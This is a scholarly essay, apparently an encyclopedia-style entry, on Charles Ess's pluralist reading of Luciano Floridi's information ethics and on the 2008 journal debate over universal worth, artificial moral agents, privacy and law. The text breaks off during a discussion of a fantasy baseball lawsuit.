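# Charles Ess on Luciano Floridi's philosophy of information and information ethics

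## Floridi's theory and Ess's pluralism before 2008

Information ethics is a moral theory that the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi began to publish in 1999 and developed at Oxford and Bari. Its central claim is that everything that exists, living or not, deserves some minimal respect. It rests on a wider programme that Floridi calls the philosophy of information, which takes information as the basic category for describing what exists. Charles Ess is an American philosopher of digital media who wrote a doctoral thesis on analogy in Kant, taught at Drury University in Missouri and later moved to the University of Oslo. Ess wants an ethics for the internet that people in very different cultures could share without giving up what makes them different. He edited a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* on Floridi's theory in 2008, and the two had been exchanging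 ideas and editing each other's work since at least 2005.

### Everything as an informational object

People had used the phrase "information ethics" for many topics, including plagiarism, libel, the digital divide and hacking. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi sorts these by the role that information plays for a moral agent. An agent uses information as a resource, produces more of it, and affects the information around her. Floridi thinks an ethics that considers only one of these roles will miss things. If it considers only how people use information, a hacker can reply that he did nothing with the files he opened, when the wrong lies in the unauthorised entry itself. Censorship involves more than one role, because it affects the same person as both a reader and a writer.

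Floridi's unusual step is to describe every entity, including the acting person, as an informational object, rather than treating information only as content that people hold and pass around. Such an object consists of data, which give its properties and present state, and operations, which determine how it reacts to what happens to it. Floridi took this model from object-oriented programming, in which software bundles data with the procedures that work on them. He illustrates it with a chess pawn in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*. A good player sees the pawn as a set of properties (white, standing on a certain square) and rules for how it moves, captures and gains promotion, rather than as a bit of wood, so a cork can replace the wooden piece if it goes missing.

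Floridi uses "infosphere" to mean all informational objects and their relations. In this sense, it covers the whole of reality, not just the internet.

None of this commits Floridi to the view that people are nothing but data. Any description, he holds, belongs to a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features under which someone describes a thing for some purpose. Take a woman called Mary. One can describe her as that particular individual, as a human being, as an animal, as a living thing or as a physical body. An engineer who rates a lift for eight passengers needs only the last of these, while Mary's doctor needs several. Each step up drops some observable features and takes in more of the world. At the informational level, which Floridi places at the top, Mary shares a description with a digital customer profile, and she is still a human being at the level where that matters. (Whether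 this makes the theory a kind of relativism became one of the disputes of 2008.)

### Minimal worth, and the four norms

Floridi's ethics begins with the claim that all entities have some intrinsic worth simply as informational objects. To support it, he tests Kant's view that only rational beings have worth in themselves. He imagines removing Mary's properties one at a time until only a brainless body remains. Many people would still want to say that she deserves some respect, and Kant's criterion cannot explain why. An ethics centred on life does better, but Floridi finds it arbitrary to stop at living things. He asks why existence and its preservation cannot matter in themselves if life and its preservation can, and adds that moral concern has historically widened from the citizen to the biosphere.

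This argument seems stronger as an objection to Kant than as a case for the worth of informational objects. Someone could say that we owe Mary's body respect because of the person she used to be, and still deny that we owe a stone any. Floridi's strategy allows for this up to a point, since part of his aim is to shift the burden of proof. Once critics agree that ordinary human beings are not the only things with worth, they need a reason for drawing the line where they do.

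This worth is also small, and other claims can override it. On this view, a doctor who kills bacteria to save a child has not necessarily done wrong, even though the bacteria had some worth.

Floridi calls the theory patient-oriented. A moral patient is anything whose treatment can be right or wrong, whether or not it can act, and Floridi puts the patient rather than the agent at the centre of ethics. Environmental philosophers who defend the moral standing of all living things had already done this. Floridi takes their position and substitutes existence for life, which makes his theory ontocentric (centred on everything that exists) rather than biocentric. He also replaces suffering with something more general, which he calls entropy. He uses the word for the destruction of an informational object, or for its corruption, in which it loses some of its properties but continues to exist in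 a poorer form. This differs from the physicist's entropy, and the choice of word later caused trouble.

Four norms, which Floridi numbers from zero, tell agents what to do about entropy:

- Norm 0: agents ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- Norm 1: they ought to prevent it.
- Norm 2: they ought to remove it.
- Norm 3: they ought to promote the flourishing of informational objects, and of the infosphere as a whole, by preserving, cultivating and enriching their properties.

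The norms are ordered so that breaking a lower-numbered one is more blameworthy and following a higher-numbered one is more praiseworthy. Someone who burns a library violates norm 0, someone who restores the damaged books follows norm 2, and someone who adds to the collection follows norm 3.

### The problem Ess brought

Ess started instead from the internet's global spread. In 1998, about 84% of web users were in the United States. By 2007, more than a billion people had access, and Asia had a larger share of them (35.8%) than Europe (28.3%) or North America (20.9%). In *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics*, Ess (2007) contrasts these figures with the fact that computer ethics was still largely the work of Western ethicists.

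He had seen the practical side of this at a series of conferences on culture and technology that he and Fay Sudweeks, a researcher in Australia, started in 1998. At the first one, two speakers described how Western designers who took openness and equal access for granted encountered Aboriginal communities in which some knowledge is secret and nobody may speak the names of the dead. Similar reports came from Kuwait, Malaysia, the Philippines and elsewhere. In *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, Ess (2020) calls this pattern "computer-mediated colonization", in which designers build their values into software and the people who receive it may not notice them.

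Ess rejects a single code of ethics for everybody, which in practice would probably be a Western one. He also rejects relativism, which leaves each culture to its own norms. He argues that relativists want everyone to be tolerant while denying that any norm holds for everyone. And if no norm applies across cultures, force may be the only way left to settle conflicts between them. He wants a global ethics to deal with both local and global issues, keep local traditions alive, and still supply shared answers to the central problems.

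Countries sometimes agree on ethical rules because trade depends on them. China accepted international protections for the human subjects of medical research, although they were alien to the foundations of Chinese thought, because membership of the World Trade Organization depended on it. Similarly, the European Union's data protection rules spread because countries that want trade involving personal data have to match them. Ess welcomes such agreements as a minimum, but they bypass cultural differences, and he wants a relationship that engages with them.

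For the same reason, Ess is unhappy with a modus vivendi, in which groups live side by side without trying to resolve their differences. He links the idea to John Rawls's overlapping consensus, a little unfairly, since Rawls distinguished the two. He credits Floridi with the objection that modus vivendi pluralism doesn't actually exist, and adds that tensions between groups who merely tolerate each other easily turn violent.

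### Pros hen pluralism

Ess's own proposal comes from a remark of Aristotle's about the word "healthy". An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. Neither meaning reduces to the other, but both refer to health. Aristotle's phrase for this relation is *pros hen*, "towards one". It distinguishes "healthy" from a word like "bat", whose two meanings, an animal and a piece of sports equipment, are unrelated.

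Ess applies the structure to ethics. Two cultures may interpret the same norm through entirely different practices, without sharing any detailed belief. Pros hen pluralism therefore differs from the ordinary search for common ground, meaning some element that both sides hold in identical form. Ess fears that this search tends to exclude whatever does not fit.

Ess relies on phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, to judge whether two practices point towards the same norm, because no formula can settle the question. People use phronesis to work out what a norm requires in their own circumstances and to judge whether a foreign practice is a reasonable interpretation of a norm they recognise. Plato's model for such judgment is the ship's pilot, who sometimes errs and can correct the error. Several judgments about one case may be legitimate. Ess counts phronesis as a virtue because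 people get better at making such judgments through practice, and he returned to this virtue in his later work.

Ess used this method around 2000, while helping to write research guidelines for the Association of Internet Researchers. A Norwegian colleague pointed out that Norway restricted the recording of people in public places much more tightly than the United States did. But both countries justified their rules by what the people being recorded could expect. Ess concluded that the two rules applied the same value differently.

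Privacy is the larger and harder case. In Germany and the United States, privacy is primarily an individual good and right, and is tied to a view of the self as separate and autonomous. Confucian thinkers see a person as made up of relationships. Buddhists treat the self as an illusion that causes suffering and should be overcome rather than protected, so wanting individual privacy can look shameful. Yet people in China and Thailand do protect what they call privacy, chiefly that of the family or the group. Ess reads all four countries as oriented towards privacy in different ways, just as apples and appetites are oriented towards health in different ways.

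It is a good example, but it also raises some difficulty for the theory. In *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, Ess notes that the case for data protection in Thailand, China and Hong Kong was mainly economic, because online commerce needs it. A German who regards privacy as a condition of autonomy and an official who regards it as good for business may support similar laws, but it isn't obvious that they share a norm. Ess also reports there that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insist on Western-style individual privacy. Where that happens, the cultures are becoming more alike, leaving fewer differences for pluralism to preserve.

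### What Ess saw in Floridi

Floridi's work on privacy connected his ethics, in which everything is an informational object, with Ess's concern about cultural imperialism. Floridi first presented his paper on privacy in June 2005 at a workshop in Trondheim that Ess organised with the Norwegian philosopher May Thorseth. It appeared in 2006 in a journal issue that Ess and Thorseth edited, and Floridi thanked Ess for suggestions on the final draft.

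In *Four challenges for a theory of informational privacy*, Floridi asks the reader to picture patients on a hospital ward. Thinner partitions and sharper hearing let the patients learn more about one another, which leaves them less privacy. Privacy therefore depends on how much an environment resists the flow of information. Floridi also holds that a person's information is part of what she is, so taking it is more like kidnapping her than trespassing on her property.

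Floridi answers the worry that his theory is just another Western one by arguing that it needs only a "lite" ontology, a thin account of what exists that different traditions can fill in for themselves. Its agents do not have to be persons, since organisations and artificial constructs also qualify. They also do not need a substantial self and may consist of bundles of properties and processes. The attraction for Ess is clear, since disagreement about the self made privacy so hard to discuss between Western and Buddhist thinkers, and the lite ontology left that question open. Ess took it as a shared framework within which each culture could interpret informational privacy in its own way, with privacy as the "one" of his pros hen structure. In 2007 he named Floridi, alongside the American computer ethicist Terrell Ward Bynum, as a theorist whose work already contained the pluralism he was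 looking for.

Ess had met a similar idea before. The political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes thin moral ideas, such as justice in the abstract, which many cultures accept, from the thick versions that each culture works out in detail. In 1998 the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom used this distinction to explain a Thai online discussion group. He found that the internet supplied a thin global culture and that the thick local culture continued within it, even resisting English as the common language. Floridi similarly pictures a future in which people share an informational ontology much as they share basic English, while keeping their native languages. Ess names Hongladarom's paper as the first model for his own pluralism and does not include the lite ontology in that history. He therefore probably recognised his own idea in Floridi rather than getting it from him.

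The likeness is limited because Walzer's thin layer consists of moral ideas, while Floridi's is a way of describing things. Two cultures could agree completely about how information flows through a hospital ward and still disagree about whether anyone has a right to stop it. Floridi himself considers informational privacy a fundamental and inalienable right, and he calls its absence from the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights a shortcoming. He answers traditions that ask people to extinguish the self by saying that there must then be a self to extinguish. Ess's pluralist reading therefore fits the ontology in Floridi's paper better than it fits the ethics.

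### Hiruta's objection

Later in 2006 Ess published his main statement of pros hen pluralism in the next issue of the same journal, whose co-editors this time included Floridi and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu. The issue grew out of a 2005 conference in Oxford that, as Capurro (2008) recalls in *Intercultural Information Ethics*, addressed whether information ethics favoured Western values and interests.

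The same issue carried a critical response by the political theorist Kei Hiruta. He thought Ess had conflated two kinds of diversity, one among cultures and one among ethical theories. He found Ess's claim that the world *needs* this pluralism weak as social science, but was more persuaded by the claim that it would be desirable. His most damaging point was that Ess had left the "one" unclear, because he called for shared responses to central ethical problems without making clear what these were. Capurro agrees, and adds that the call for unity is in tension with the call for diverse judgments.

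Ess does not directly answer Hiruta's objection in his 2020 article. He cites Hiruta twice, once for the distinction between the theoretical and the cultural levels, but he replies mainly to objections from the Confucian ethicist Pak-Hang Wong. One of these, close to Hiruta's, is that pros hen pluralism gives too much room to different interpretations of the good and is no help when people need to take a stand against, say, racism or violence against women. Ess concedes that pluralism is only one tool among several and that people must sometimes take a stand. When he takes one himself, he starts from human freedom, as Kant does, and derives from it norms of respect, equality and rights. These norms give the "one" some content, but it is the sort of content that would have worried a critic of Western ethics, and Ess admits that taking such a stand may shade into monism.

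Hongladarom (2021) gives a fuller answer in *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*, proposing that the "one" is whatever norms people in a globalised world happen to agree on at a given time. He tests this idea on Thailand, his own country. In traditional Thai culture, he writes, the powerful have a great deal of privacy and ordinary people have rather little. He finds no privacy norm that this view shares with the liberal one. The two agree only on more general beliefs, such as that killing and cheating are wrong. If he is right, Ess's best example works for Thailand only to the extent that Thais give up the traditional view, as Hongladarom thinks they are now doing. Otherwise, the shared norm has to become so general that it is no longer about privacy.

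## The 2008 special issue and the dispute over universal worth

By 2008 Ess thought Floridi's theory was ready for a coordinated review. The result was a double issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 10, numbers 2–3), published in September 2008, with nine papers, an introduction by Ess and replies by Floridi. Ess arranged the papers in three groups. The first five criticise or test Floridi's ethics. Bernd Carsten Stahl and Philip Brey question its foundations, and the other three papers deal with artificial agents and law. In the second group, Herman Tavani and Alison Adam defend Floridi's ethics. In the third, Rafael Capurro attacks its underlying ontology and Soraj Hongladarom extends it.

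### Ess's assessment

Ess (2008), in *Luciano Floridi's philosophy of information and information ethics*, judges the theory largely by his own question of how people in different cultures could share an ethics. He calls it a promising basis for a global ethics because its lite ontology leaves room for local traditions. He argues for this only briefly, mostly referring readers to Floridi's paper on privacy and his own article on pluralism. Judging by his summaries, only one of the nine papers, Hongladarom's, takes up the problem of cultural difference. So the feature Ess valued most received much less scrutiny than Floridi's claims about worth and agency.

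Ess treats most of the objections as reasons to refine the theory. He describes Stahl and Brey as friendly critics who want to repair it, and he finds only a few contributors, such as Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, more doubtful that it can be saved. He does not know whether Floridi's answer to the charge of relativism will satisfy the critics, or whether Brey, Johnson and Miller will accept that they have missed the point. He expects more debate about how far the theory can guide information law, and he is unsure that anyone can bridge the gap between Floridi and Capurro, whose approach comes from Heidegger.

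In *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) replies separately to each of the nine papers, but not to Ess. In the opening pages he thanks Ess for his advice, doubts that anyone could improve on Ess's synthesis, and says he owes him more bottles of wine than he can remember. The 2008 debate was therefore between Floridi and Ess's contributors, and it contains no rebuttal of Ess.

Ess also writes that Floridi took the criticism constructively and refined the theory where his critics asked him to. That is true of some of the replies, but Floridi conceded almost nothing to Stahl or Brey. He calls Stahl's contention groundless, and he compares Brey to someone who makes a good knife handle, forgets to attach the blade and then complains that it doesn't cut.

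### Stahl on universality

Stahl asked how a theory that depends on a level of abstraction can claim to hold universally. As Ess summarises the objection, someone who makes a claim at one level has to defend it against people who describe the same things at another, and it is unclear what the defence could appeal to. If a stone's worth shows up only when someone describes it as an informational object, a builder who describes it as building material seems free to ignore that worth.

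Stahl preferred discourse ethics, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory that norms are valid if everyone affected could agree to them in free and rational discussion. It gives people a procedure to which they can bring their own descriptions of the world. Stahl thought that it avoids relativism more clearly than Floridi's theory and gives more specific practical guidance. He meant the comparison to suggest improvements to information ethics, not to refute it.

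Floridi begins with a worry about human dignity. He recalls that at a conference in the 1990s, a famous computer ethicist compared him to the Nazis, who tattooed numbers on their prisoners, because he described people as information. He replies that an informational description diminishes people no more than a biologist's description of them as primates does.

On relativism, his answer is that people choose a level of abstraction for a goal, and that some levels serve a given goal better than others. A child can treat his father's shoes as ships, but when the child is Columbus and wants to reach America, that description is useless. Stahl had considered two other ways out: choosing the right level might itself be a moral duty, or the infosphere might be the highest level. Floridi rejects both. Several levels may serve the same goal, just as a hammer and a shoe can both drive a nail, and levels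 rarely form a hierarchy. (His earlier example of Mary, with the informational level at the top, does make Stahl's second reading understandable.)

Floridi then lists five things that people might mean when they ask an ethics to be universal, and argues that his own does well on all of them:

1. It applies to everything that moral discussion concerns. Floridi claims a wider scope here than most rivals have.
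2. It is impartial, and so does not discriminate against things for being non-human or lifeless.
3. Everyone could accept it without coercion. As a prediction this asks too much, since the existence of the Ku Klux Klan would then count against human rights. As a standard, Floridi thinks it reduces to the first two senses.
4. It is inclusive, in that it can take ever larger circles of interested parties into account.
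5. It is not relativist, because it does not treat every level of abstraction as equally good.

Discourse ethics differs most from Floridi's theory on the third item, which Floridi deals with too quickly. A theory on which everything deserves contempt would apply to everything impartially, yet nobody would have to accept it. For Habermas, a theory's scope and impartiality do not settle whether the people affected could agree to it.

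Floridi's appeal to goals raises another difficulty. He says that an informational level works well if one wants to discuss ethics in an ontocentric and more inclusive way, but that goal already includes the conclusion. Someone who cares only about creatures that can suffer has a different goal, and can use Floridi's rule to pick a different level. Floridi does not say who should choose between these goals, or how.

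He does mention a better candidate, dealing with the new moral problems of the information society. People who disagree about worth could share that goal and compare theories by their results. Floridi (2009) made much the same point to later critics in *Understanding Information Ethics*, saying that one should first ask whether an informational approach to ethics helps. But an approach can help without being right about worth. For example, privacy law might improve if judges treated personal data as part of a person, but that would not show that a stone deserves respect.

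In 2008 Floridi did not answer Stahl's claim that discourse ethics guides action better, though he praised the comparison and hoped for more work on it. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) criticises an ethics of global communication that he describes as Habermasian. He argues that it has to explain which principles of communication it favours and why, and that any explanation may impose one culture's values on others. He adds that people need some shared description of the world before they can talk, and concludes that such an ethics could be based on his information ethics. This reply is stronger than his 2008 one, but it supports only the need for a shared description. Stahl could accept that need and still doubt that everything described has worth.

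Ess did not try to settle the matter. Whether Floridi's defence would satisfy his critics was, he wrote, "now a crucial question".

### Brey on toxic waste

Brey (2008), a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, accepts much of the theory in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*. He agrees that an ethics limited to human beings is untenable and that at least some inanimate objects deserve respect, but he objects to extending this to everything. He argues that we can respect a thing without thinking that it has worth in itself. A flag deserves respect for what it symbolises, and other people's belongings deserve it because they are useful or dear to their owners. Even if organisms, rocks and works of art all had intrinsic worth, they might have it for different reasons. Floridi looks for one minimal feature that they share, but Brey sees no argument that there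 has to be one.

Brey then makes what he calls the anti-egalitarian argument. If things have worth simply as informational objects, a human being seems worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and a work of Shakespeare no more than pulp fiction. Brey expects Floridi to reply that some things have additional worth. But the theory assigns worth to things only as informational objects, so any additional worth must come from outside the theory. Brey concludes that the theory gives very little guidance at best and may give the wrong guidance.

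Floridi replies that he never claimed everything has the same worth. Someone who says that all physical things are extended does not mean they are all the same size. Similarly, everything can have a minimal, overridable worth while some things have much more. Environmental ethicists value all life and still accept culling, and Buddhists treat killing an animal as a minor offence and killing a human as a far more serious one.

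This answers the charge that Floridi values people no more than toxic waste, but it doesn't explain where differences in worth come from. We can compare two bodies by measuring their extension, but Floridi offers no similar measure of worth. His four norms rank kinds of action, so they don't help someone who can save only one of two objects decide which to save. A defender could point out that toxic waste destroys many other things, so getting rid of it reduces entropy overall. That seems right, but it explains only why the waste is dangerous, not why a person matters more than the waste does.

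Floridi hints at a source for the ranking. He denies that any single account of intrinsic value is the correct one, and says that several correct accounts can support each other like the stones of an arch. Other accounts could then explain why people matter more, and information ethics would supply only the minimum. This position is coherent, but it means Brey is right that the ranking comes from outside the theory. Floridi insists that a few general principles help enormously with practical problems, but Doyle (2010) still found the practical implications mostly unclear.

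The minimum needs support too. Brey takes Floridi to argue that because certain objects deserve respect, they must have intrinsic worth. Floridi says that this confuses a cause with an inference. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat, but one can't conclude that every car that fails to start has a flat battery. Likewise, he holds that things deserve respect because they have worth, and not that worth follows wherever there is respect. This is fair as logic, but it leaves open how anyone knows that the worth is there. At this point Floridi shifts the burden of proof. We lack arguments that anything is worthless in itself, he says, so we should respect everything by default until someone gives us a reason not to. (He adds that he has other arguments elsewhere.)

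Brey puts the burden of proof on those who want to extend intrinsic worth to new things. He follows the environmental philosopher Baird Callicott, who held that we need good reasons before we start valuing new things for their own sake. Floridi thinks that we should have to justify hating more things, but not loving more things. He also recalls how often people have denied the worth of slaves, women and foreigners, and says it would be odd to presume that those who denied it were right until proved wrong.

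The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Slaves could suffer, reason and object to their treatment, so anyone who ignored them was ignoring plenty of evidence, and there is no similar evidence for a stone. Doyle similarly complains that Floridi fails to show why moral concern should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Once respect brings duties to prevent and remove entropy, looking after one thing also takes time and money away from another. Floridi can limit these trade-offs by allowing almost any other claim to override the minimum, but the more easily it is overridden, the less difference it makes to what anyone should do.

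Brey's other main objection is that worth cannot be intrinsic if it depends on an observer. Information in the ordinary sense does depend on one. We can read a tree's age from its rings only because we have concepts of trees, rings and time, which a Martian might lack. Floridi has a more basic notion, in which reality consists of differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them. Brey accepts that this could be true but finds no compelling argument for it. Floridi himself holds that nobody can know these differences as they are in themselves, and Brey asks why they should give anything worth.

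Floridi answers that water's being H2O is not subjective just because chemists choose to describe it chemically. A level of abstraction depends on someone's purposes, but also on the thing described. This is a good reply to the claim that a chosen description must be subjective. But chemists can test what water consists of, while Floridi says that his ontology is metaphysics and not science, so he needs other support for it. Also, nobody thinks that water deserves respect because it is H2O. Even if everything is objectively informational, that does not answer Brey's question about worth.

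Brey proposes keeping respect but dropping universal intrinsic worth. Many inanimate things would then deserve respect because of their value to people or animals, and he leaves open whether everything has at least a little such value. Ess describes this as a move back towards a biocentric ethics, but Brey's proposal is not biocentric, since many rocks and artefacts would still deserve respect. Floridi calls it conservative, anthropocentric and strongly Western. "Anthropocentric" is more accurate than "biocentric", although Brey also counts value to animals.

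### Hongladarom and the goodness of being

Hongladarom (2008), in *Floridi and Spinoza on global information ethics*, offers an answer to Brey's question of why merely existing should give a thing worth. He compares Floridi with Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher who held that there is a single substance, God or Nature. He reads both as ethical naturalists, who ground judgments of right and wrong in what reality is like. Critics of naturalism object that we cannot derive how things ought to be from how they are. Hongladarom replies that Spinoza, and presumably Floridi, never separated the two. On this view, moral terms have force because they pick out actions that lead to a richer and fuller reality.

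Floridi warmly endorsed this and said that Hongladarom had explained the point better than Floridi had in any of his own writings. He agreed that if reality contains no value, nobody can extract any from it. But if being and goodness belong together from the start, as he thinks Plato and Spinoza saw, then one can draw moral lessons from the world without committing a fallacy. He mentioned Genesis, in which God repeatedly rejoices at the goodness of what he has made. He conceded that the approach may attract only those who accept a "spiritualistic" form of naturalism, and that anyone with a materialist view like Hume's will struggle with it.

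This concession weakens Floridi's reply to Brey, in which he asked critics to show that something lacks worth, as if everyone naturally started from respect. A materialist who sees no goodness in bare existence does not start there, and Floridi gives her little reason to change her view. He admits to Brey that agreeing with Plato and Spinoza does not guarantee that he is right. His whole theory of worth seems to depend on the premise that being is good, and choosing a useful level of abstraction cannot establish that premise.

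Ess welcomed the comparison because it connects the theory with Confucian and Buddhist thought as well as with Spinoza, which matters for an ethics with a global audience. Floridi later cited Ess on these Asian connections, and said they were unplanned and did not come from studying the sources. Such independent agreement is some evidence that the idea can gain acceptance across cultures. But these traditions already find goodness in nature, and a global ethics also has to appeal to people who don't.

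Hongladarom also applies Spinoza to cultural difference, arguing that just as no finite mind can fully describe Spinoza's God, people will always conceive of one reality in many ways, often depending on their needs, goals and desires. When groups meet, their systems become "calibrated" with one another, which is possible because they already belong to the same reality. In Ess's view, this complements the lite ontology and strengthens Floridi's defence against relativism.

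The appeal to calibration improves on the reply to Stahl because it explains how people with different goals could come to understand each other. But calibration can go badly. Two groups may converge because they have reasoned together, or because one of them designed the software and the other had to adapt to it, which Ess calls computer-mediated colonization. Habermas's condition that discussion be free and rational would distinguish these cases, so Stahl's proposal to draw on discourse ethics would be most useful for judging how people arrive at a shared description.

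## The 2008 exchange on artificial agents, privacy, law and entropy

Stahl, Brey and Hongladarom wrote about things as moral patients. Floridi also holds that some artificial things can be moral agents, and several of the other six papers are arguments for or against that claim. The rest are about how his theory can help with privacy and the law, and what he means by entropy.

### Machines as moral agents

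Floridi had set out his view of artificial agents in a 2004 paper with his Oxford collaborator Jeff Sanders. On their account, an agent must, at a chosen level of abstraction, interact with its environment, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it changes its state. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It doesn't need a mind or free will, and it doesn't have to be a computer. Floridi includes companies, governments and a tank with its crew.

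Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, objected that this argument confuses claims made at two levels of abstraction. For example, someone who watches only the trades of a share-trading program may find it autonomous because nobody tells it what to buy, while the people who wrote it can describe it as carrying out their instructions. In a passage that Floridi quotes, Johnson and Miller distinguish being autonomous within a level from being autonomous "writ large". According to Ess, they also feared that people who accepted machines as moral agents would overlook or deny human responsibility for designing and using the machines.

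Floridi called Johnson and Miller's paper a caricature and told readers who wanted to know his real views to read another contributor. Some of his complaints seem fair, judging by the passages he quotes. Johnson and Miller attributed to him the belief that computational models capture reality, which he says he is too much of a Kantian to hold. They also attributed to him the belief that two systems with the same results must be equivalent, and he replies that he knows a dishwasher does the job differently from him. They wrote that scholars who study computers in society have a stake in *not* establishing machines as moral agents, but having a stake in that conclusion is not evidence for it.

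His answer about levels is weaker. He says that artificial agents are autonomous at exactly the level he and Sanders specified, and that the real issue is whether anyone has a better one. But this grants that they are autonomous only at that level, and his own rule, which he used against Stahl, is that people choose a level for a goal. Treating a program as an agent may help to trace which part of a system caused some damage, but the designer's level is probably better for deciding who should pay for it. A later critique, *Levels of abstraction and morality*, similarly objects that Floridi and Sanders's moral agents are essentially systems viewed through a particular level.

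Johnson and Miller also held that it is a matter of human convention whether a computer's operations count as moral action. Floridi calls this relativism, and asks why anyone who believed it would worry about engineers building moral agents. But people can have good reasons to worry about a convention. For example, the law treats companies as persons by convention, and this often protects the people who own or run a company from paying its debts.

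In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller (who also wrote with Johnson) and Wolf (2008) asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They imagined a table that controls what the agent does, and compared the user's view of the agent with the designer's. If nothing can modify the table, the designer's view shows that the agent is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for it. If the table is fully modifiable, the agent may meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. It would then have "learning\*" and "intentionality\*", where the asterisks mark that these may differ from the human kind. Even then, the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility.

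Floridi says he agrees with this paper entirely, with one reservation. He doubts that an agent stops being a moral agent once someone can trace its behaviour to a designer, since neuroscience might one day explain human behaviour just as thoroughly. But he agrees with the paper about designers, and says he has never attributed moral responsibility to machines, only accountability.

He explains the difference using parents and their adult children. If a man in his thirties turns out to be a serial killer, people may blame his parents bitterly, but the parents won't go to prison. In Floridi's terms, they may be responsible for their son's behaviour but not accountable for it. Likewise, engineers are responsible for what they design and how they design it, even if they are not accountable for what it later does.

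This answers part of Johnson and Miller's worry, since a machine can be accountable without its makers being blameless, and Floridi insists that designers of learning agents have a heavier duty of care. But Johnson and Miller were worried about what people would do with the idea, and the example strengthens that worry. The parents stay out of prison but their son can be sent there, whereas nobody can imprison a machine gun. If its designers are responsible but not accountable, they may face only blame, and then no one is penalized. Designers also build a gun to a specification and sell it to an army, which parents don't do with a son.

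Floridi's own cases suggest that the label "moral agent" adds little. In October 2007 a computerised anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise. The army first suspected a software fault, but the eventual verdict was a mechanical problem combined with human negligence. Floridi also discusses three armed robots that the US army sent to Iraq that year. He recommends setting clear criteria for them, checking their specifications, and perhaps concluding that nobody should have built them. These proposals are sensible, but they all concern what people should do, and one can adopt them without calling the robots moral agents.

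Floridi's view is more attractive where no single person caused the harm. He recalls that in September 2008 Google News picked up an undated copy of a 2002 article about United Airlines' risk of bankruptcy and ran it as current news. Other services passed it on, automated trading programs reacted, and the share price fell from $12 to $3 before recovering to $9.62 by the end of the day. It is hard to find one person whose decision explains the fall. Floridi thinks ethics should pay more attention to such combinations of people and machines, even ones as simple as a driver with her car and its GPS.

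The paper he had recommended in place of Johnson and Miller's, Adam's *Ethics for things* (2008), supports this idea. Adam drew on actor-network theory, an approach in the sociology of technology that treats both people and things as parts of the networks that produce an outcome. She also used Daniel Dennett's account of "as if" intentionality, on which we treat something as if it had beliefs and aims, and Lorenzo Magnani's idea that objects can be "moral mediators". As Ess summarises her, dogs and seat belts can then count as moral agents, though not as responsible ones that can properly be blamed.

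Floridi was delighted by the link with actor-network theory, which had not occurred to him. A seat belt fails the conditions he had set with Sanders, since it can't change its own rules, but he did not remark on this. Adam's class of moral agents is therefore much wider than his. In an earlier paper, *Delegating and Distributing Morality*, she had argued that treating databases of personal data as moral agents need not be a problem, as long as people balance what they delegate to things against what they keep for themselves. Johnson and Miller feared that people would delegate too much, and distinguishing responsibility from accountability doesn't establish where the limit should be.

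Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, considered the whole project unnecessary. He asked why we should create millions of artificial moral agents when the earth already had some six billion moral agents. Floridi does not address this question in his reply.

### Privacy and reasonable expectations

In *The ontological interpretation of informational privacy* (2005), Floridi set out a theory of privacy in which a person's information is part of who she is. Herman Tavani broadly defended this theory but raised two challenges to it.

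The first was to separate informational privacy from psychological privacy. Someone can wrong me by learning things about me, or by causing me mental harm whether or not he learns anything. If I am my information, these start to look like the same injury. Floridi admitted that he had not discussed the difference, and now said that the two are separate in the ordinary sense. The theft of a British Ministry of Defence laptop with the personal details of 600,000 people, for example, was a huge breach of informational privacy with no obvious psychological counterpart. In his own ontological sense there is no sharp line between the two, because a person's mental life is part of her identity. He gives the example of counter-terrorism officers who secretly recorded the MP Sadiq Khan talking to a constituent in jail, which one can describe as either kind of breach. The distinction Tavani wanted therefore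 holds for the ordinary concept of informational privacy, but under the ontological concept people have to agree on it in each case.

Tavani's second and more important challenge was to distinguish a loss of privacy from a violation of it. A woman walking alone on a beach loses some privacy when another walker appears, but the walker hasn't wronged her, as someone who hid a camera in her bathroom would have. If privacy is only resistance to the flow of information, as Floridi holds, both cases are simply losses. Tavani suggested dividing the infosphere into contexts and counting a loss as a violation only in those where people can reasonably expect privacy. His restricted access/limited control theory was already a framework of this kind. Floridi accepted both the distinction and the remedy, and said the remaining task was to develop them into a full theory.

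With this remedy, the ontology no longer determines what is wrong. What people can reasonably expect depends partly on local rules and habits, as Ess had found when he compared Norwegian and American rules on recording in public. Tavani's amendment therefore suits Ess's pluralism fairly well, because countries could share an account of how information flows and still differ about where to expect privacy. It fits less well with Floridi's comparison between taking someone's information and kidnapping her, because someone who walks past a woman on a beach gets information about her without doing anything like kidnapping. Ess treats Tavani's paper as a counterpoint to the charge that information ethics gives no practical guidance. The paper does counter that charge, but only with an account of reasonable expectations that Tavani had to add.

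### Baseball statistics and the reversibility test

Burk (2008), in *Information ethics and the law of data representations*, applied the theory to a lawsuit over fantasy sports leagues. In these leagues, competitors pick imaginary teams of real players and score according to how those players perform. Baseball players and their teams claimed control over the use of their statistics in such games under the right of publicity, which lets celebrities in the United States control the commercial use of their public persona. A federal trial court rejected the claim in 2006 because the statistics were historical facts and did not involve the players' character, personality, reputation or appearance.

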